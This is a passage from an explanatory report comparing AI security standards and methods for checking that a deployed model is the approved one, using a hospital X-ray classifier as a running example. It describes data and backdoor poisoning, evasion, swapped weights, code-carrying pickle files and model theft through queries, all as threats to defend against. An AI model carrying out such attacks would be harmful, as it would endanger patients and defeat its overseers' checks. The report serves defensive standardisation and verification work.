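| ISO/IEC 27091, privacy in AI | Final draft, July 2026 | Guidance | Organisation | Training in part |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published December 2023 | Requirements | Organisation | Training and behavioural, through procedures |
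| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Published 2025 | Guidance | Organisation, for each AI system | Behavioural |
| ISO/IEC 5259-3, data quality management | Published 2024 | Both | Organisation | Behavioural, through accurate data; training in part |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness of neural networks | Published 2023 | Assessment method | Product | Behavioural |
| ISO/IEC 24970, event logging | Final draft | Requirements | Product | Serving and behavioural |
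| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Draft | Guidance | Product | Behavioural |

Nearly all the security requirements apply to organisations, while the documents about the model itself cover its behaviour or its logs. None of the ten documents is mainly about the simplest check, which is whether a model file is the one its developer released.

### Whether general security standards are enough

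In March 2023 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a review of this question, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023). It argued that AI is essentially software, so whatever protects software can protect AI if someone explains how. For example, a quality assurance standard might contain measures against "data manipulation" without mentioning data poisoning. Since poisoning is a form of data manipulation, the measures already apply, at least to some extent, and companies mainly need guidance explaining this.

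I think this is the best case for relying on general standards, and it works well for file and serving integrity.

 A weights file is a file like any other, and a threshold is a setting like any other.

Bezombes and colleagues also gave reasons why the approach falls short. Companies comply with ISO/IEC 27001 as organisations, but the right protection depends on the particular system. The opacity of some models makes software quality assurance harder, because a reviewer can spot an error by reading code but not by reading a model's weights. Data and components pass through many hands, and few organisations trace them from start to finish. Much of the research on adversarial examples and poisoning was also too unfinished to give committees working defences to standardise.

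They also objected that machine learning models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Users therefore need reliable metrics to tell an attack from a normal error, and even good metrics reveal large attacks better than small ones. Suppose the classifier normally finds 95% of collapsed lungs and the hospital sees 300 cases a month. It will find about 285, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.95 × 0.05), or roughly 4. An attack that hid 50 cases would be obvious once radiologists had read all the X-rays, but one that hid two would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

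The hardest case in the review was continuous learning, where a model retrains on the data it receives in use. Every correction from a radiologist could then change the classifier before anyone had time to check the data. Bezombes and colleagues thought this would require continuous validation and perhaps continuous certification, which were conceivable but still needed research. They concluded that general standards could only partly reduce the risks.

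ISO and IEC have since filled some of the gaps. Clause 5 and Annex B of ISO/IEC 27090 appear to explain how ordinary security applies to AI, as Bezombes and colleagues wanted. SC 27 had already been working on ISO/IEC 27090 for about three years when *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) called for a new ISO standard against adversarial threats. ISO/IEC 42001 and the 5259 series, both drafts at the time of ENISA's review, now cover the tracing of data, so the remaining problem is mostly putting it into practice. Standards for testing are further behind. In June 2026 the documents on verification and validation and on statistical methods for robustness were still drafts, and work on red teaming had barely started.

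*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) proposes a compromise that keeps ISO/IEC 27001 as the foundation and adds security controls for AI. ISO/IEC 27001 allows organisations to take controls from any source, so a supplier can adopt a measure against poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090 and enter it in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor can then check whether the supplier carries it out. This gives the guidance some force, although the supplier still decides which measures to adopt.

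Industry opinion seems mixed, though the fifteen interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) are too few to be conclusive. Three participants said that existing security measures could support the technical robustness of at least part of their AI, but two of them worked in non-technical roles. Another participant objected that current ISO standards don't assess anything in a mathematically proven way. This criticism is fair for management system standards, but ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an exception.

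On the evidence so far, general standards are close to sufficient for file and serving integrity if an organisation treats its models as assets and chooses suitable controls. They help with training integrity by limiting who can access the data, but offer little to someone who suspects that poisoning has already happened. They are clearly not enough for behavioural integrity.

#### Accidents and design flaws

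A separate criticism is that ISO/IEC 27090 is too narrow even as a standard for AI. IsecT's objection that it neglects accidents and insiders has some support in the drafts. The scope in ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025) covered "security threats and failures", but the published version covers "security threats and compromises". This wording matters because a model can fail without an attacker, while a compromise usually involves one. ISO27001security adds that the final draft gave too little attention to harm beyond the organisation that owns the system, which in the hospital's case would include harm to patients. The same post concedes that standardising anything in such a fast-changing field is extremely difficult.

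Other ISO/IEC standards cover much of what is missing from ISO/IEC 27090. ISO/IEC 5259-3 covers data quality problems such as the labelling firm's faulty instruction sheet, ISO/IEC 27001 covers dishonest employees, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers harm to patients. The omissions are therefore less serious for a company that uses all four standards than for one that buys only ISO/IEC 27090 and assumes it is complete.

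Using all four has its own difficulties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that isolated controls can create false confidence, and recommends that standards address the interfaces between components and between life cycle phases. Suppose the hospital notices that the classifier is missing small collapsed lungs. Its security team follows ISO/IEC 27090, finds no sign of an attack and closes the case without the supplier's data quality team, which could have found the faulty instruction sheet, being told.

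## What European and US standards add

The hospital still needs a document that both covers attacks on models and contains requirements. ETSI published one in December 2025, and CEN-CENELEC has drafted another that could gain legal effect under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, NIST has produced a vocabulary of attacks and begun adapting its general security documents to AI.

### EN 304 223

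ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), applies to AI systems meant for deployment, including those with deep neural networks. It therefore covers the X-ray classifier but not a prototype that a university builds only for research. It is free to download, which makes it easier to study than ISO/IEC 27090.

The standard began in the UK. According to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, it builds on the UK government's code of practice on AI cyber security and on guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. ETSI turned this material into a Technical Specification in April 2025, and national standards bodies then voted on a revised text. The standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a trace of its UK origin.

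The change from Technical Specification to European Standard required national bodies to publish or endorse EN 304 223, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard, by 30 September 2026.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases, and the principles contain 72 numbered provisions in all. By a simple count, 49 provisions contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should".

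| Phase | Principles, in short | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff about AI threats; design for security; manage risks; keep people responsible | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Track and protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
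| Maintenance | Supply updates; monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Dispose of data and models safely | 2 | 0 |

The wording of EN 304 223 is strictest where an organisation has to keep records or control access. All six provisions on the supply chain contain "shall", compared with two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring. For instance, system operators have to keep logs but are only advised to analyse them. The standard is therefore firmer on file and training integrity than on behavioural integrity.

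#### Who has to do what

Most of the provisions name the party responsible. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it. Data custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles.

If the hospital runs the classifier on its own computers, the supplier is the developer and the hospital is the system operator. The hospital then has its own duties, such as testing the classifier with the supplier's support before deployment. If the supplier runs the classifier in its data centre, the supplier is both developer and operator, and the hospital's radiologists are end-users.

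This division helps with the silent update, in which the supplier replaced version 1 with version 2 without telling anyone. EN 304 223 requires system operators to tell end-users before updating a model, so the supplier would have broken that requirement. But the standard entitles the hospital only to notice. The right to refuse version 2, or to keep using version 1 while the hospital runs its own tests, would have to come from the contract.

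Developers and system operators also have to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The supplier would have to do this for the public model it starts from, and the hospital for the classifier. Developers also have to release cryptographic hashes for the components they pass on. Standards rarely require this kind of support for file integrity checks.

ETSI requires developers, custodians and operators to check and clean data when they design a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The corrections that the hospital's radiologists enter therefore need checking before the supplier trains on them. ETSI doesn't specify how to check the data, so a quick look for missing entries might satisfy an undemanding auditor.

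The standard defines "affected entities" as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A patient whose X-ray stays at the bottom of the queue is directly affected, so the patient falls outside this category and isn't an end-user either. The word "not" may be a drafting mistake, but it matters because one provision recommends supporting affected entities after a security incident.

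#### How precise the requirements are

An auditor can easily check some requirements by asking for the inventory of assets, the policy for reporting vulnerabilities or the record of where public training data came from. Other requirements are impossible to meet fully. For example, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. No known image classifier withstands every adversarial example, so an auditor has to decide how much resistance is enough. ETSI's companion document on assessing conformance, TS 104 216, was still in development in early 2026, according to techUK.

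The public claims for the standard go further than its text. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee and co-wrote ENISA's 2023 review with two others, told Help Net Security (*A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, 2026) that organisations can have "full confidence" in the resulting AI systems. EN 304 223 itself contains the much more defensible warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

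### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems for screening job applicants. A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The supplier of the X-ray classifier would probably be a provider.

The cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) is that these systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

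prEN 18282's definition of cybersecurity uses the word "malicious", which comes from a recital. The article uses the broader word "unauthorised". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't impose duties, so the article's word should prevail.

A supplier can't tell from this article how many altered X-rays to try or how many failures are acceptable. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards. According to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had adopted the law. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it reflects the legal requirements and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal.

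Citation gives a provider who follows the standard a presumption of conformity. Suppose two providers sell similar classifiers, and the first follows a cited cybersecurity standard and keeps the evidence. An authority must then presume that the first provider's classifier meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The second provider may legally use its own methods, but it has to show why they satisfy Article 15(5), and an assessor may disagree.

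The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. If a standard covers poisoning but not stolen passwords, following it does not show that passwords are protected. The presumption also does not show that a classifier is safe from attack.

Private organisations thus write texts that can settle what a law means in practice. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman called for more openness about this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

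### The structure of prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 is meant to become the harmonised standard for Article 15(5). Patrick Bezombes, who co-wrote the ENISA review, is involved in CEN-CENELEC's work on it. The introduction, scope and list of clauses are free to read, and DIN sells the whole draft from €149.80 (DIN, 2026).

Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI and determines which risks are relevant. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. These steps feed into the provider's overall risk management rather than forming a separate process.

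The clause on measures follows Article 15(5) almost word for word. It has a subclause for each of the five threats, and each subclause covers the five kinds of measure, which makes a grid of 25 cells. The table applies this grid to the X-ray classifier, using invented examples.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Have two firms label every X-ray | Relabel a random sample | Set aside the suspect firm's labels | Relabel the images and retrain | Limit the share of labels from any one firm |
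| Model poisoning | Use only starting models from known publishers | Compare the starting model with an independent copy | Stop using models built on it | Retrain from a clean starting model | Have radiologists read some low-scoring X-rays early |
| Evasion | Train on deliberately altered images | Look for unusual pixel patterns | Send suspicious X-rays to a radiologist | Retrain against the new attack | Set a maximum wait for every X-ray |
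| Confidentiality attacks | Round the scores | Look for unusual numbers of queries | Suspend the account | Close the interface that leaked information | Limit the queries each account can make |
| Model flaws | Test every make of scanner separately | Compare scores with radiologists' findings | Warn the hospital | Correct the flaw and release a new version | Switch off the ranking for one make of scanner |

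prEN 18282 uses the word "control" more narrowly than ISO/IEC 27001, where it means any security measure, including locks and staff screening. In prEN 18282, a control limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. For example, a maximum wait limits the harm to the patient if someone succeeds in altering an X-ray, though it doesn't prevent the alteration.

The grid is useful because it makes gaps visible. For example, a supplier that spends its whole budget on clean data may have no plan for retraining after poisoning. But the measures in the 25 cells don't all have to be equally good. A confidentiality attack is hard to "resolve" because the provider can't make stolen weights secret again. CEN-CENELEC accept that techniques are not equally mature for every type of system. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative if it justifies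 the choice in its technical documentation.

This flexibility seems necessary, since the draft covers systems as different as image classifiers and language models. It also weakens the scope's promise of "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, because two assessors could reasonably disagree about what was attainable for a small supplier. A separate subclause covers threats to generative models, but it is about a page long at most, so it can't go into much detail.

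#### Testing

The clause on testing has subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, the exploitation of a model or algorithm, and combined tests such as red teaming. It also covers the life-cycle events that trigger a test, which matters whenever the supplier updates the classifier.

One subclause covers assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 X-rays to hide collapsed lungs from a classifier, and succeeds on 30 without access to the model's weights but on 700 with access. The same classifier would withstand 97% of attacks in the first test and 30% in the second, so a result means little unless the tester states how much the attacker is assumed to know.

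The clause, including the acceptance criteria at the end, takes up less than four pages of the draft. That is enough to require a type of test and set conditions for it, but probably too little to describe a procedure that two laboratories would carry out the same way.

#### What the draft excludes

CEN-CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity out of the requirements. An informative annex recommends using an AI management system, following good software engineering practice and including AI in an organisation's information security management, but a provider can conform without following these recommendations.

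The exclusion avoids duplicating ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards, but it complicates the protection of model integrity because attackers can often tamper with a model by conventional means. Suppose an intruder steals a technician's password and raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.95. This alters the classifier's outputs, which Article 15(5) is meant to prevent, but the theft of the password falls outside prEN 18282. A supplier that followed the draft fully would still need other evidence that its passwords were secure.

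The swapped weights file raises a similar problem. The scope describes model poisoning as an attack on "pre-trained components used in training", which includes the public model the supplier starts from. On a literal reading, it doesn't include the finished classifier on the download server, because that won't be used in training. The draft's binding annex on AI-specific assets may cover the finished weights, but the scope would be clearer if it mentioned them.

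Other EU laws fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act covers conventional security in many products. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard for it to 18 November 2026. But the Act excludes medical devices, which have their own regulation, so it wouldn't help the supplier of the X-ray classifier.

### The status of prEN 18282 and the Act's new dates

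The ballot on CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026 and was due to last 12 weeks, according to ISS (2026), so it should have closed at the end of July. In Germany the public could comment until 15 July. The public catalogue entries don't give the ballot result. prEN 18282 was still a draft in mid-November 2026, so it gave no presumption of conformity.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a catalogue entry from June, gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC could meet it if the ballot went well, particularly as an exceptional measure described by CEN and CENELEC (2025) allows some AI standards to skip the second vote. But the same entry gives August 2025 as the due date for the stage that began in May 2026, so some scepticism about January is reasonable.

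After publication, the Commission still has to review and cite the standard before the presumption applies. The best comparison is EN 18286, on quality management for the AI Act, the first standard approved in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. If prEN 18282 appeared on time and also took about three months, the presumption would begin around mid-April 2027. The review could take longer, because the Commission has more to examine in a standard with technical tests than in one about company procedures.

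The EU has postponed the duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists delays in preparing standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

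If the April 2027 estimate is right, a company selling software to screen job applicants would have less than eight months between the citation and its deadline, while the supplier of the X-ray classifier would have more than fifteen. If the Commission hasn't cited a cybersecurity standard by a provider's deadline, Article 15(5) will still apply, and the provider will have to show compliance in other ways.

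The new regulation allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law gives equal protection, so the supplier's duties for medical devices could change again. Many of the harmonised standards meant to accompany prEN 18282 were also unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed those on risk management, logging and dataset quality as still under development.

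### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and profile

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from March 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences. It separates predictive AI, such as the X-ray classifier, from generative AI, and classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition gave more space to generative AI, including supply-chain attacks and prompt injection into AI agents.

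NIST's taxonomy lets people describe an attack precisely. It distinguishes between poisoning that makes a classifier fail on everything (availability poisoning), on one patient's X-ray (targeted poisoning) or only on images with a white square (backdoor poisoning). A defence against one may not work against the others. An ordinary accuracy test, for example, would expose availability poisoning but not a backdoor.

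NIST uses "integrity" in yet another way. An attacker violates integrity by making a system perform badly against its objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. An altered X-ray that hides a collapsed lung is therefore an integrity violation, even if the model's weights, configuration and training data are intact. This meaning is close to behavioural integrity but narrower, because it requires an adversary. A supplier that says it has "tested integrity using NIST's taxonomy" may not have checked any files.

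The taxonomy contains no requirements. It explains that many defences have theoretical limits or make a model less accurate.

US federal agencies must apply controls selected from NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, to their information systems. The catalogue contains over 1,000 controls and enhancements. An overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular technology or use. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, multi-agent systems, and AI development. Early in 2026 it circulated an outline of the predictive AI overlay.

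Overlays could work well for model integrity because SP 800-53 already has a control on using tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. An overlay could specify that "information" includes the 100-megabyte weights file, the threshold and the system prompt. The agency would need no new type of control, and an assessor who already knows how to check software would have little to learn. Overlays are less promising for behavioural integrity because the general catalogue has less to adapt.

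The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST issued a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Only the first is directly about protecting models. The profile also suggests priorities for each outcome, so a hospital's managers could use it to decide what to work on first, but the hospital's technicians would need a more detailed document.

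### The OWASP AI Exchange as a source

The OWASP AI Exchange, the free guide whose contributors supplied 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, has also influenced the European documents. EN 304 223 lists related publications under most of its 13 principles, and the AI Exchange appears under ten, more than any other publication. The 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy and ISO/IEC 27001 each appear under one. OWASP says it also contributed to the standard for the AI Act.

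OWASP places no copyright restrictions on its AI Exchange guide, so committees can reuse the text in documents they sell. Contributors can add a new attack within days, while a standards committee needs months or years. But nobody has voted on the guide, and its content can change at any time, so a claim to "conform to the AI Exchange" would mean little without a date.

ISO/IEC 27090 and prEN 18282 cover similar attacks, but they were not developed independently. They share definitions, source material and some of the same people. CEN-CENELEC, for example, took its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 with only small changes. Agreement between the standards therefore carries less weight than if two separate groups of experts had reached the same conclusion. If the AI Exchange had overlooked a type of attack, the standards could easily have overlooked it too. The overlap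 does help suppliers working to several of these documents, who will rarely have to learn a new list of threats.

### Legal force and level of detail

| Document | Requirements or guidance | Legal effect | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | None by itself | About a page per attack |
| EN 304 223 | Mostly requirements | None by itself | One to three sentences per provision |
| prEN 18282 | Requirements, in draft | None yet; presumption of conformity if the Commission cites it | 25 combinations of threat and measure, plus testing |
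| NIST's taxonomy | Guidance | None | High on attacks and the research behind them |
| NIST's overlays | Selections of controls | Depends on how federal agencies adopt them | Specific to each use of AI |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Guidance | Voluntary | Outcomes and priorities |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Guidance | None | High, 383 pages |

EN 304 223 is a European standard with requirements, and the draft prEN 18282 would be one too, but they relate differently to the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 at the Commission's request, and it has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. EN 304 223 has no such annex, and a supplier that conforms to it fully gains no presumption of conformity with Article 15(5).

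A government could still make EN 304 223 binding, as Australia has done with EN 303 645, another ETSI standard, which covers the security of consumer devices. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), an Australian trade report, describes rules in force since 4 March 2026 that require makers of smart devices to meet security standards based on EN 303 645. The UK government wants wider adoption of EN 304 223, and techUK expected the British code of practice to be updated to match it, but a code of practice is much weaker than a law.

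In general, the documents with legal effect contain less technical detail than those without it. This is partly deliberate, because legislators and standards committees want requirements that last for years and suit many products, while the details of attacks change every few months. But a supplier can satisfy a broad requirement with a weak measure. EN 304 223, for example, requires developers who offer an interface to outside customers to limit attacks through it, and suggests restricting the rate of access. A limit of a million queries a day would count as a restriction, but it would hardly slow down someone who needs 50,000 queries to steal a model.

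For now, the hospital can get the most from these documents by combining them in its contract. EN 304 223 sets out the duties and who has to carry them out. ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Exchange help in choosing the measures, and NIST's categories help in describing the attacker. The hospital could then require the supplier to show that the classifier still finds 90% of collapsed lungs when an attacker with a copy of the weights can change every pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. EN 304 223 contains no such figures, so the hospital and the supplier would have to agree on them.

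## Checking that a model is the approved one

A performance figure in the contract is of little use if the hospital runs a different model from the one the supplier tested. A hospital that holds the model file can check file integrity in about a second. Serving integrity is harder to check, especially when the supplier runs the model in its own data centre.

### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. The supplier publishes the hash of its 100-megabyte weights file, and the hospital compares it with the hash of its own copy.

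Suppose one of the 25 million weights is 0.0371 and an intruder changes it to −0.0371. In the usual four-byte format, this flips one bit out of 800 million. The file stays the same size, and the classifier probably still scores almost every X-ray the same way. But each of the hash's 256 bits has an even chance of changing, so about 128 will differ and the comparison will fail.

The failed comparison proves that the file isn't the released one. It doesn't show which weight changed, whether the change matters, or whether an intruder or a faulty disk caused it. The hospital can reject the file and download another copy without knowing any of this.

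A matching hash does not prove that the file is the approved one, because an intruder who controls the supplier's download server can replace both the file and the hash displayed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier signs the hash with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature. The hospital should get the public key by another route, such as an annex to the contract, because a key from the download server could be the intruder's.

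Large models usually come in many files. The language model that drafts the hospital's reports might have thirty files of weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes (tokens). If the supplier signed each file separately, an intruder could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. The supplier therefore signs a manifest, which lists every file with its hash.

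Before loading the model, the hospital would:

1. verify the signature on the manifest with the supplier's public key;
2. hash every file, compare the results with the manifest, and reject the model if a file is missing or unlisted;
3. check that this manifest is on the hospital's own list of approved versions;
4. load the same copy that it has just checked.

The third step is easy to forget, but without it an intruder could replace version 2 with a genuine copy of version 1 that has a known flaw, because the signature on an old release normally stays valid. The fourth step matters if the files are on a shared drive, where someone could swap them after the check but before loading.

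The procedure fails if someone steals the supplier's private key. It also can't detect poisoned weights that the supplier signed in good faith.

### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a model and carries one signature over the whole list. It works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged. The list can include configuration files, tokenizers and datasets as well as weights. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signature file's outermost layer is a bundle in the format of Sigstore, an existing project for signing software.

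The specification lets a company sign a model with its own certificate system, a self-signed certificate or a bare key. The company can also use Sigstore's "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in through an identity provider. The buyer then checks the signature against the identity it expects, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

These options give the buyer different levels of assurance. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate in the supplier's name, so the hospital can trust one only as much as it trusts the route by which the certificate arrived. Before relying on a model described as "signed with OMS", the buyer therefore needs to know which kind of key the supplier used and how to confirm that the key is the supplier's.

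OpenSSF argues that signing matters for machine learning because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. However, signatures protect only the buyers who check them. Adoption seems to be at an early stage. The security company HiddenLayer reports that two model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the format. But employees of HiddenLayer, NVIDIA and Google wrote the announcement of the specification, so this mostly shows that its sponsors are using it.

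### Model files that run code

Some model formats can carry program code, including Python's pickle, which the machine learning library PyTorch has long used for saved models. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and one of them can call any function on the computer. An attacker could use it to copy the hospital's patient records to an outside server before the classifier scores any X-rays.

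The hospital must therefore check the signature before loading the file. Computing a hash is safe because it reads the bytes without following any instructions in them. A valid signature shows who released the file, but not that the file is harmless, since the supplier's computers could have been infected.

A format that can't contain instructions is safer. Safetensors, for example, stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. However, some models come with separate Python files that define their calculations, and those can still run code. The manifest should cover these files, and someone should read them.

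### Bills of materials

A manifest lists the files the hospital receives, while a bill of materials lists what went into making them. For the classifier, it would include the public model the supplier started from, the X-ray datasets and the software libraries, each with its version. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI models and datasets.

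Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in the public starting model. A hospital with a bill of materials for each of its 40 AI products can search those documents for the model in minutes. Without them, the hospital has to ask 40 suppliers whether they used it, and some won't know.

The hospital can't verify most of this information itself. It doesn't hold the 200,000 training X-rays, so it can't compute their hash, and it can't tell whether the supplier left a dataset off the list. A signature on the bill of materials would show who made the claims, which helps if they turn out to be false.

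### Attestation of a running model

Checking the file on disk doesn't show what is running, so serving integrity needs evidence from the machine itself. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor in which software runs in isolation, so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change it. Current hardware can protect an entire virtual machine, including calculations on some graphics processors. It can also produce attestation, which is signed evidence about what is running:

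1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents. This hash is called a measurement.
2. As further components load, the system adds their hashes to the record. One common method computes a new value *r′* = *H*(*r* ‖ *h*), where *H* is the hash function, *r* the old value, *h* the component's hash and ‖ means joining the two. Each component affects the final value, and nobody can remove one afterwards.
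3. The customer sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the measurements with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. The random number prevents the supplier from replaying an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

#### How the weights and the prompt enter the evidence

The hardware usually doesn't measure the weights directly. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the hardware's evidence covers an open-source inference server, the program that runs the model. The server hashes the weights when it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The customer trusts that hash because anyone can read the server's code. If a bug made the server hash one file and load another, the evidence would not reveal the error.

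*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends this to individual answers. Its design hashes the base model together with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a larger model, once at startup and reuses the hash. For each answer, it signs a statement that links the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the output.

Anything outside the evidence can change without the customer noticing. The table applies this to the hospital's two models.

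| Component | How it can enter the evidence | What could happen if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference software | The hardware measures it at launch | A dishonest server reports the hash of one model and runs another |
| Weights | The server hashes them while loading | The supplier replaces version 1 with version 2 |
| Adapter | The server hashes it with the base model | Extra weights make the reports less cautious |
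| System prompt | The server includes it in the statement for each answer | Someone deletes the sentence about uncertain scores |
| Threshold and other settings | The server hashes the configuration file | A technician raises the threshold to 0.95 |

The customer also needs a list of expected values. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. This is close to what serving integrity requires, but the operator appears to be the one approving the versions. A hospital that wants to approve versions itself would have to compare the policy with its own list.

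#### Cost and remaining trust

Performance doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 8 billion weights on one graphics processor, with and without protection. Protection reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by about 15% with a single request. The first token of an answer took 9% to 16% longer to appear. They tested only one fairly small model, so the slowdown could differ for models that need many processors.

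The greater difficulty is that customers can't demand attestation from a supplier that doesn't offer it. Where it is available, they still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the manufacturer's signing keys and the server's code. A matching hash is also of limited use if the supplier keeps its weights secret, because it shows only that the model is the same one as before, and that model may have been bad.

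*Attestable Audit* offers a good answer to that last problem. An auditor's software runs in a protected environment, where it tests the secret weights and issues a certificate that links the results to the weights' hash. The hospital could then learn that the model with this hash found 96% of collapsed lungs in a given test, and that the same model is now scoring its X-rays.

A cheaper option is for the service to sign each answer without special hardware. The proposal *AEX* (2026) does this for language models, and can reveal many cases in which an intermediary altered a request or an answer in transit. But it explicitly does not aim to prove which weights produced the answer or that there was no hidden prompt. If the signer is dishonest, the signature shows only who signed the answer.

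### Tests through an interface

A customer without attestation can still compare outputs, which is fairly easy for the X-ray classifier. The hospital keeps 200 X-rays with the scores that version 1 gave them and resubmits them every week. The same model should return the same scores, apart from small rounding differences, while a retrained model will change nearly all of them. If the supplier secretly sent a random 10% of images to a cheaper model, the chance that all 200 would still go to the approved model is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. If the supplier diverted only 1%, that chance would be 13%, so the hospital would need to test more images or repeat the test over more weeks.

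The supplier could recognise the repeated X-rays and send only those to version 1, so the hospital should change the set regularly. To do this, the hospital needs a trusted copy of version 1 or a stock of images that version 1 has already scored.

Language models are harder to check because they normally choose each token at random, so even the approved model will give different answers to the same question. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues tested this with two small models and 100 questions, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause the mismatches. Testers therefore have to compare many answers statistically.

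#### Model Equality Testing and its limits

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential early test of this kind. The tester collects answers to the same questions from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model. For any two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the interface returns only text). It then computes

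*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(interface, interface) − 2*S*(reference, interface),

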